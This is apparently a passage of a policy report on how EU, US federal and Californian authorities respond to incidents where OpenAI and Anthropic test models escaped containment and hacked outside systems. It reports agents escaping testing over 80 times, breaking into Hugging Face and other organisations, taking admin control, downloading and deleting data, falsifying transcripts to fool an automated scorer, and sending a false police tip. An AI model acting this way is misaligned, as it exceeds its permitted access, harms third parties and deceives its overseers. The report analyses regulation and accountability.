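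The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) criticises the EU for spending weeks petitioning a private American company. It wants the AI Office to be able to test models' hacking abilities itself rather than rely on developers' reports. That would require more staff as well as access to the models.

### The AI Office's staff

In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply by Virkkunen that Pisonero Hernández reported. Virkkunen added that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. A month later, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) put the unit that evaluates the most advanced models at 36 people.

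*EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported on 31 July that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The safety unit would almost double if all of them joined it, but McNeil does not report how the Office would divide them between safety and its other work.

Criticism of the staffing began before the break-ins. According to LaCasse, Politico reported in April that officials inside the AI Office considered it understaffed and without enough authority in the EU's hierarchy to respond to a major crisis. In May five members of the European Parliament from several political groups warned the Commission that the Office's resources did not match its tasks. Eight think tanks have since asked for 160 staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' Czech article *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The article predicts that enforcement will depend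 mostly on complaints until the team grows.

In October, after the announcement of the extra staff, the AI researcher Harshvardhan Pandit still thought the responsible unit needed "many more people and technical expertise", ZDFheute reported.

The break-ins support Pandit's view. Anthropic's wider search for containment breaches left 9.2 million transcripts to review, and Anthropic gave that job to Claude. Forty officials would each have to read 230,000 of them. The Office would need to check samples, build its own automated search, or trust the company's. Trusting the company's search is risky, since Anthropic's first one missed one of the four incidents.

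#### Borrowing expertise

Outside experts can fill some of the gap, especially in technical work such as designing tests. The Scientific Panel alone has more members than the safety unit had staff in June. But Commission officials still have to decide what to accuse a company of, answer its lawyers and defend any fine in court. They also need enough technical knowledge to judge the experts' advice.

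Experts also need access to the models. The Next Web reported in July that the AI Office's external evaluators had struggled to get access to some of the most advanced ones, including Mythos. The Commission has been able to compel access since August, which should help with any model on the EU market.

The EU is adding more testing capacity. In July the European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced a call to set up an EU evaluation capacity, which would support the AI Office and start work in 2027. ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are also building a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity, due by the end of 2026. Neither was ready when the AI Office questioned the two companies in October, but both could help in a case that lasts a year or more.

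The Tech Policy Press article suggests combining the UK institute's expertise with the EU's power to enforce. The institute tested the first Mythos months before ENISA tested any version, but it depends on companies' goodwill for access. According to Techzine's source, it did not get Mythos 5.1 either.

### How long a case could take

The Commission has never completed a case against the developer of a general-purpose AI model. Its cases under the Digital Services Act are the closest comparison, because the Commission both investigates large companies and imposes fines under that law too.

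The case against the social network X was slow. The Commission asked X for information in October 2023, opened formal proceedings on 18 December and issued preliminary findings in July 2024. It fined the company €120 million on 5 December 2025, almost two years after opening the case, over its misleading blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The Commission was still investigating other parts of the case, including how X handled illegal content.

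The Commission settled a case against TikTok much faster, in 105 days. It opened proceedings on 22 April 2024 over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. It suspected that TikTok had launched the rewards without first assessing their risks. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and offered to withdraw them from the EU permanently. The Commission made that commitment binding on 5 August.

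If the Commission opened proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, a case as long as the one against X would end around the end of 2028, and one as short as the TikTok case would end in spring 2027. The TikTok case also began with a suspected failure to assess risks, the accusation the Commission is reportedly considering now. But TikTok could end the dispute by giving up one feature, whereas an AI company would have to change how it tests its models, and the Commission would need time to check that the changes worked.

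A long case would also concern models that customers no longer use. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only three months after its release, and the model already had a successor. A fine in 2028 could still punish a company for careless testing in 2026, but it would do little to make that model safer.

### Whether American pressure weakens enforcement

Critics fear that the EU will enforce its rules less strictly because of pressure from the United States, and an EU official told AFP that dependence on the country influences enforcement. ZDFheute, which reports both points, does not name the official or give an example. The official may have meant that the Commission had softened a particular decision, or only that everyone involved is aware of the risk.

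McNeil points to Europe's reliance on software from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The Next Web notes that Europe has no leading AI developer of its own, although the French company Mistral is competing. In October 2026 Elon Musk's SpaceX throttled Ukraine's drones, which according to President Volodymyr Zelensky left civilians more exposed to Russian attacks. Carolan (2026) reports in *Europe’s AI Future and Security Challenges Take Center Stage at Dublin Summit* that a planned European alternative to SpaceX's Starlink network is not expected before 2029. Like the export stop, the throttling gave European governments a recent example of losing American technology at short notice, though it was unrelated to the AI Act.

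The US government has also retaliated over EU technology rules before. The State Department imposed visa bans on five Europeans later in the same month that the Commission fined X. They included Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen the Digital Services Act. In July 2026 McNeil reported that recent antitrust fines on American technology companies had angered President Donald Trump. Commission officials therefore have good reason to expect a hostile reaction if they fine OpenAI or Anthropic.

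Those fines are also evidence against the critics, because the Commission imposed them despite the likely reaction. According to McNeil, the EU fined large technology companies billions of euros within about a week in late July. Virkkunen has also defended the EU's rules in public. At a summit in September, she argued that the US was arriving at the same protections through its courts and state laws, while Washington took the opposite view, according to *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026). Around the start of October, she said that the EU would keep enforcing its rules, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

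The Commission's actions on the break-ins support the same conclusion, though less strongly. The public mention of recalls that Cornelißen reported in September, the formal questions in October and the reported preparation of proceedings in December each increased the pressure on the companies. Neither company has yet lost money or sales because of these steps, so the Commission could still back down without much difficulty.

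A case about hacking by AI models may also provoke Washington less than one about social media. The US government cut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June because of how they could be misused. That would make it awkward for Washington to dismiss Europe's concern about such models as an attack on American business, even though the White House opposes strict AI regulation.

Outsiders might not be able to tell if the Commission gave in to American pressure. It could respond to pressure by taking longer over the case, accepting commitments or imposing a small fine, but it might also do any of these because it has too few staff or doubts that the Act covers testing. The AI Office had also planned a "constructive dialogue" with developers before its powers began, an official told Tech Policy Press. American pressure would be a more convincing explanation if the Commission pursued a Chinese or European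 developer over a similar incident while leaving OpenAI and Anthropic alone.

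## The US federal response

The closest American counterpart to the EU's requests comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law. On 14 October 2026, the day Euronews reported on the EU's questions about the break-ins, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are compulsory demands for documents or testimony. The FTC has no AI safety law to apply, so to bring a case it would have to show that the companies deceived consumers or treated them unfairly. That would be difficult when the known victims are organisations. The White House has mostly relied on voluntary promises from AI companies, although it took a harsher tone in October.

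### The investigation so far

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* calls this the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents.

Accounts differ on when the FTC investigation began. An FTC spokesperson told CBS News that it opened in the summer. A senior official told the New York Post that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had started it "a few weeks ago", but also that it began before the Hugging Face attack in July, according to Constantin's *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (2026). If the investigation predates the attack, the FTC was first concerned about something else, and it could bring a case that has little to do with the break-ins.

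Each FTC demand is more than 50 pages long. According to an unnamed source in Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026), the agency asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the FTC confirmed sending the demands but declined to comment further. Anthropic described its demand in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Almazora's *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (2026) lists the subjects as consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security.

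The FTC also plans to seek information from METR, which could be a useful witness because it investigated the Hugging Face attack. But AI companies may share less with outside investigators if a regulator can later demand what those investigators learned.

On 26 October, the day Anthropic pitched its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that a spokesperson said individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name the companies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic had warned in its prospectus of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on AI safety. Curi thinks the FTC's focus on Anthropic appears to confirm that warning. The evidence for this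 is thin, since OpenAI received a demand for documents the same day. No further step by the FTC had become public by early December.

### How a civil investigative demand works

Section 20 of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC demand documents, written answers or testimony from anyone who may have information about a possible violation, including people it does not suspect. A commissioner has to sign the demand, which must describe the conduct under investigation and the law that may apply.

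A company that objects has to go through several steps:

1. Its lawyers meet FTC staff to discuss what it will hand over. Many disputes end here, because the staff can narrow the demand or allow more time.
2. The company can petition the FTC to limit or cancel the demand. It normally has 20 days, or less if the reply is due sooner. For the demands of 14 October, that period would have ended around 3 November unless the FTC extended it. The commissioners decide on the petition themselves, and the FTC normally publishes it, so a company that objects formally also makes the dispute public.
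3. If the company still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Under *United States v. Morton Salt*, a Supreme Court decision from 1950, the court checks that the agency has authority to investigate, that the demand is not too vague and that the information is reasonably relevant. The FTC does not have to show that the company probably broke the law.
4. If the company disobeys the court's order, the judge can hold it in contempt and impose fines until it complies.

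Section 6(b) of the same act also gives the FTC a milder tool, which lets it study an industry without investigating a particular violation. In 2025, the FTC used it to order seven companies to answer questions about their chatbots' effects on children and other users. The FTC uses a civil investigative demand, by contrast, to gather evidence for a possible lawsuit.

### What the FTC would have to prove

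Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. It has no exemption for research or unreleased models, so OpenAI could not avoid it merely because its research model was not for sale. Section 5 also applied throughout 2026. The FTC therefore avoids the dispute over testing and the problem that the break-ins happened before August, which are two of the European Commission's main difficulties.

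The FTC's own difficulty is fitting the break-ins into one of the two categories.

#### Deception

The FTC considers a practice deceptive if a claim or omission is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and affect their choices. This applies even if the company did not intend to mislead anyone.

The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is considering this route. In an earlier investigation of ChatGPT, it similarly asked OpenAI for all its public statements about what its products could do and all its disclosures of their risks, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms*. This time it could compare the companies' public assurances about safety with their internal records. According to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), The New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed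 internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Those warnings would be damaging if OpenAI was telling customers at the time that its tests were secure.

The FTC would still have to identify a misleading claim and show that it mattered to consumers. Presumably, few people chose ChatGPT because of how OpenAI isolates its test machines. A developer that says little about its testing is also harder to accuse of deception than one that publishes a detailed safety policy, because it has made fewer specific promises.

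#### Unfairness

A practice is unfair under the act if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

The people whose data was on the hacked systems could not have avoided the attacks, because they had no part in the tests. The companies would argue that the tests benefit consumers by showing which safeguards a model needs. The FTC could reply that a properly isolated test would provide the same benefit without harming those people.

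Substantial injury is harder to show. Hugging Face is a business, and public accounts of the attack on it do not describe any consumer losing money. Anthropic's incidents may give the FTC a stronger case, because Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another incident, according to the prospectus, an early version of a model used a stored password to take administrator control of a third party's system. Almazora reports that the model then viewed one person's personal data. That intrusion is probably not a substantial injury by itself.

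The FTC has often sued companies for failing to take reasonable measures to protect consumers' data. A federal appeals court accepted this use of the unfairness rule in 2015, in a case against the hotel group Wyndham after hackers stole guests' payment details. Wyndham had failed to protect its own customers from outsiders, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic ran the models that did the hacking, and the data belonged to other organisations' users. Their conduct is arguably worse than Wyndham's, but a court would have to extend the precedent to cover it.

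Ferguson seems willing to try. In September he suggested that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that lead to hacks should be liable for any harm, the Milwaukee Sun reports. However, victims cannot sue under the act themselves.

#### What the FTC could impose

*FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing ABC News, notes that FTC investigations can end in civil penalties. These penalties apply mainly to companies that break a specific FTC rule or an earlier order, and the agency usually cannot impose or seek them for a first violation of section 5.

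The more likely outcome is an order, often part of a settlement, that regulates the company's conduct for 20 years. Each violation of the order can cost the company more than $50,000. Such orders can also affect the company's technology. In 2021 the FTC made the photo app company Everalbum delete algorithms it had developed with users' photos. Anthropic warns investors that the investigation could force it to change the design of its models, and the Everalbum order gives it some reason for that warning.

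An FTC order on safe testing would have to be precise. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order against the medical laboratory LabMD because the order required reasonable data security without specifying what the company had to do. The FTC would have to write detailed rules for test environments, one company at a time. The EU's Code of Practice also lacks such rules, but it applies to every signatory.

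### How the demands compare with the EU's requests

| | EU request for information | FTC civil investigative demand |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To assess whether a provider complies with the AI Act | To gather evidence of a possible violation, here of consumer protection law |
| Legal standard | The information must be necessary for that assessment | The information must be reasonably relevant to the investigation |
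| Who can receive one | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Anyone with relevant information, including executives and outside evaluators |
| If the company does not answer | The Commission can fine it | The FTC must first obtain a court order |
| If the answer is false | The Commission can fine the company | Prosecutors can bring criminal charges over false sworn statements |
| Secrecy | Replies are confidential; the Commission has published its main questions | Replies are confidential; the FTC has not published its questions |
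| Penalty for the underlying breach | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Usually an order without a fine for a first violation |

OpenAI and Anthropic have more to lose financially from the EU's requests, but the FTC can question people under oath. It could ask who decided to restart OpenAI's evaluations in July and what that person knew about the earlier escapes, details that a written reply prepared by lawyers may not reveal.

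### Voluntary commitments

The day before the FTC confirmed its investigation, President Donald Trump hosted AI executives at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page safety agreement. Basu describes it as deliberately light. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. The companies also promised to work to ensure that their AI does not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times.

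Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

The agreement has no penalties of its own, but the FTC could give it some legal force. The agency has previously treated companies' false claims to follow voluntary privacy programmes as deceptive. If an AI company advertised its compliance with the White House agreement and then ignored it, the FTC could make the same argument. The argument would be easiest to make about the outside audits, because it is simple to establish whether a company arranged one.

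### The task force and its reporting demand

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, using the term he had ordered federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Ferguson, who is in charge of the FTC's investigation, is one of three co-chairs, so he also helps set White House policy on the companies he is investigating.

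The task force acted within a week. On 9 October Anthropic told it about further incidents, including one in which a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department website. The department had not processed any of them, and the model had not hacked its systems. An Anthropic model had also sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder. The task force responded with a statement that all AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* and pointed out that it did not specify how the government would enforce this or what penalties would apply.

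On paper, the American demand is broader than the EU's reporting duty. The visa applications would probably not count as a serious incident under the AI Act, because they caused none of the listed harms. But the EU's duty is part of a law that carries fines, whereas the task force's statement cites no law requiring companies to report. A company that stayed silent could reasonably argue that it had broken no rule, though the risk of angering the government could deter a business that needs federal contracts or export licences from doing so.

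The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October, which began a period of 120 days, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers, including "model control and accountability". Emil Michael, a defence official and co-chair, is to build a system through which companies can warn the government early about breaches and other problems. According to a White House account that Bloomberg cited, the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

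### The federal testing centre

The government also has technical staff who can test models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The center was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Trump administration renamed it and focused it more on national security and American competitiveness. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the center test their models before and after release.

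CAISI does research and voluntary testing, and its founding role did not include enforcement. Unlike the EU's AI Office, it cannot fine a company that refuses to let it test a model. It could still help the FTC judge whether a test environment was reasonably secure, since the FTC's lawyers are experts in consumer protection, not in how AI agents escape test environments.

### The argument over binding rules

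The administration gives three main reasons for avoiding new rules. It wants the United States to stay ahead of other countries in AI, particularly China, and Trump has vowed not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution. It considers existing law sufficient, and Trump and Ferguson have said that the government can use current laws against AI companies that cause harm. It also trusts the companies to supervise themselves, and Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing" at the September lunch.

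Ferguson is also cautious because he doubts the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree on limits to AI development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Such agreements could make AI safer, but they could also protect the largest companies from competition.

Critics reply that self-policing failed in the summer. OpenAI restarted the tests despite its own safety framework and warnings from its staff. Tyler Johnston's objection to relying on voluntary disclosure applies here too. Existing law also applies mostly after harm has occurred, and the FTC's search for an injured consumer shows how poorly it fits a model that escapes without hurting anyone. Much of the public seems to share these doubts. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents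 worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society.

Trump's statements on AI have shifted back and forth. In September he called fears about AI a hoax. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The administration imposed a binding export order on Anthropic in June, when it saw a threat to national security, but it objects to general rules that apply before anything has gone wrong.

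### Attempts to override state laws

The US has no general federal law on AI safety, so states have passed their own, and the administration has tried to stop them. It argues that companies cannot innovate if they have to follow up to 50 different sets of rules. Supporters of state laws answer that the federal government wants to remove the only binding rules without replacing them.

In 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. The order also directed the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers.

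An executive order cannot cancel a state law; only an act of Congress or a court ruling can. The order therefore also called for a federal legislative proposal, and the White House (2026) has since published a *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The framework had not become law when the AGORA database of AI policy documents copied it in July.

The break-ins have complicated this position. In its October statement, the task force told AI companies to cooperate fully with "federal and state law enforcement authorities", so the administration is relying on states to help deal with rogue models while trying to limit state AI laws.

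Some members of Congress want much stricter federal rules. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw AI far more capable than humans and pause the development of advanced models, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill is still pending and will lapse unless it is enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

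## The response of California and other US states

The United States has no general federal law on AI safety, so the closest American equivalent to the EU's rules is a California law, SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco. The state office that receives incident reports under SB 53 concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face. California still sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November 2026, under older and more general laws.

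### Whom SB 53 covers

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so a model can be subject to the EU's strictest duties and still fall outside California's law. The count includes fine-tuning and other later training, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by upgrading an existing model in small steps.

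A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, even if it hasn't released one. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both have far more revenue than that.

The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. OpenAI's governance framework uses the same two figures to define systemic risk.

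### What developers have to do

A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, uses outside evaluators, secures unreleased models and responds to incidents. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

The developer must also comply with its own framework, and the state can seek a penalty if the developer does not. In this respect SB 53 is stricter than the EU's Code of Practice, which a company can breach without automatically breaking the law. But the developer decides what its framework commits it to, and it can choose vague commitments that are hard to violate.

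When a large developer releases a new model, it has to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. In September, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, accused OpenAI of failing to do this for its latest models, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The group said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control.

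#### Internal use

SB 53 deals with developers' internal use of their own models more directly than the AI Act does. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of this use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The office accepts the summaries through a confidential portal, described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

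The duty applies to "any assessment" the company makes, and the law sets no minimum standard for these assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a rule can encourage companies to assess risks less rigorously, or not at all, so that they have less to report.

#### Whistleblowers

SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague if they reasonably believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or has broken the law. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished them anyway.

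Large developers must also have an internal channel for reporting concerns anonymously, give monthly updates to anyone who raises a concern, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. Such a channel could have helped the early warnings at OpenAI reach its leaders. However, someone would have had to recognise the agents' activity as a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and the staff on call in June did not think they needed to stop the test.

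#### Penalties

Penalties depend on the severity of the violation, up to a maximum of $1 million per violation. A large developer can incur one for failing to publish a required document or report an incident, making a false statement about its safety practices, or breaching its own framework. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, and must do so in court.

### Why the break-ins were not reportable

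Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
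- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

A company does not have to report deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to provoke it.

Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state legislature hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The attack injured nobody, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so only the category for deception could have applied.

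California's AI law excludes some evaluations, but the exclusion arguably does not cover OpenAI's, which was designed to measure hacking, not to make models deceive the company. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore goes too far in reporting that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena also concluded in July that the exclusion arguably does not apply. They were less sure that the agents had deceived OpenAI, and thought the increase in catastrophic risk would be hardest to establish.

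The evidence of deception has become stronger since Snow spoke, because METR has published its finding that agents falsified small parts of some transcripts. But the state would still have to show that the deception was aimed at OpenAI's controls or monitoring. OpenAI maintains that the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer. The state would also have to show that the incident materially increased the risk of a disaster on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

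Anthropic's incidents fit SB 53 even less well, because they caused no known injuries and Anthropic found no attempt by its models to conceal their actions. Mission Local reports that the law did not cover these incidents either.

Even if an incident had been reportable, the state might have learned little about it. A report needs only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI's voluntary technical report contained far more detail.

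Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." OpenAI said in July that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities about the attack, but KQED's report does not name them.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. The summer's incidents were the kind of evidence such a law should collect, but the state learned about them mostly from voluntary disclosures.

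### Action by state attorneys general

State attorneys general can also enforce older laws on consumer protection and privacy. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, Sabin reports.

Alabama also joined 14 other states in a letter demanding that OpenAI preserve its records, protect whistleblowers, and stop the type of testing that led to the attack until it could show it was safe. The states said OpenAI might have violated state and federal laws. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" the experimental model, which is misleading because the model escaped from an internal test. All 15 attorneys general are Republicans, so the demand for state action extends beyond opponents of the Trump administration, which has been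 trying to limit state AI laws.

#### California's investigation

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened a formal investigation into OpenAI by early September. He already had some influence over the company because he had approved its restructuring in 2025. In return for his approval, OpenAI signed a binding agreement that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report.

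At the end of September, California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, which he announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state says OpenAI replied mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. Bonta sued less than seven weeks after the announcement.

#### California's lawsuit

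*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the 31-page complaint, filed in San Francisco Superior Court, makes two main claims. The first is that OpenAI created a public nuisance by testing advanced models without enough safeguards and monitoring. The second is that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading users and the public about its testing. Neither claim depends on whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack.

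The complaint also reveals that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. It also says that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and that some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. These figures could help the European Commission, which asked OpenAI how many incidents there had been. If OpenAI gave the Commission a much lower number, it would have to explain the difference.

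A public nuisance in California is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or comfort of a considerable number of people. California courts have applied the concept broadly, and in 2017 an appeals court upheld its use against former makers of lead paint. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. But lead paint was in many people's homes, whereas the known victims of OpenAI's agents are mainly organisations, so the state will probably have to show that the danger extends well beyond the organisations the agents entered.

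To prove the second claim, the state must show that specific statements about testing were likely to mislead people. It does not have to show that a consumer suffered a substantial injury, which the Federal Trade Commission would have to show to prove that a practice was unfair.

Bonta attributes the attack to a culture at OpenAI that prioritises growth, according to Deccan Chronicle's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an AFP report. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab faces. Anthropic's incidents partly support this argument. But OpenAI had more warnings beforehand, and other labs having the same problem would not excuse misleading the public about it.

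California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the harm, give up profits and pay $2,500 per violation. The penalties could add up to a large sum, depending on how the court counts violations. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

### The lawsuit under California's computer crime law

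Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, had already sued OpenAI in the same court on 29 September. It argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

The case rests on section 502 of California's Penal Code, which prohibits knowingly accessing a computer system without permission. LASST alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems without permission or caused that access, took or used data, and introduced a "computer contaminant", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

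LASST also relies on a California law, in effect since January 2026, that bars defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law matters here because no human at OpenAI directed the attack, but it removes only that defence. LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. The warnings in May and June show that staff knew agents could escape. It is harder to prove that OpenAI knew they were entering Hugging Face's systems, because the company did not connect the attack to its own models until a week after it ended.

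OpenAI can also question whether LASST is entitled to sue. Section 502 lets the owner or lessee of a computer system sue if they suffer damage or loss, and the systems attacked were Hugging Face's. The law on autonomous AI likewise refers to harm "to the plaintiff". Hugging Face would have a much clearer right to sue, but chose to work with OpenAI to repair the damage, as Huxiu notes. A business can have good commercial reasons for that choice, so the courts may not rule on who is liable unless someone else sues.

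### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act sets up an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

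Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026, the same month as the Hugging Face attack. According to Huxiu, the law expressly makes development a trigger for regulation and requires yearly outside audits. Its main disclosure duties still begin when a company deploys a new or substantially changed model, so oversight before release comes mainly from the audits and the assessment of internal risks. An audit could have examined whether OpenAI acted on warnings from its own staff, a question that METR agreed not to investigate.

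Arnold and Llerena point out that both laws define a critical safety incident in the same words as SB 53. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would therefore raise the same doubts in all three states, and New York's shorter deadline would not help if the company did not have to report the attack.

### The proposal for an emergency shutdown

On 18 November, two days after the state sued OpenAI, Newsom released recommendations for strengthening California's rules. They would require companies to have verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They also call for mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment, broader incident reporting, and a power to limit AI that designs its own successors. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor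 of California, 2026) lists four outside experts who advised on the proposal, including Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson.

None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation then, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The legislature would have to decide what counts as an emergency, who could order a shutdown and how a company could challenge the order.

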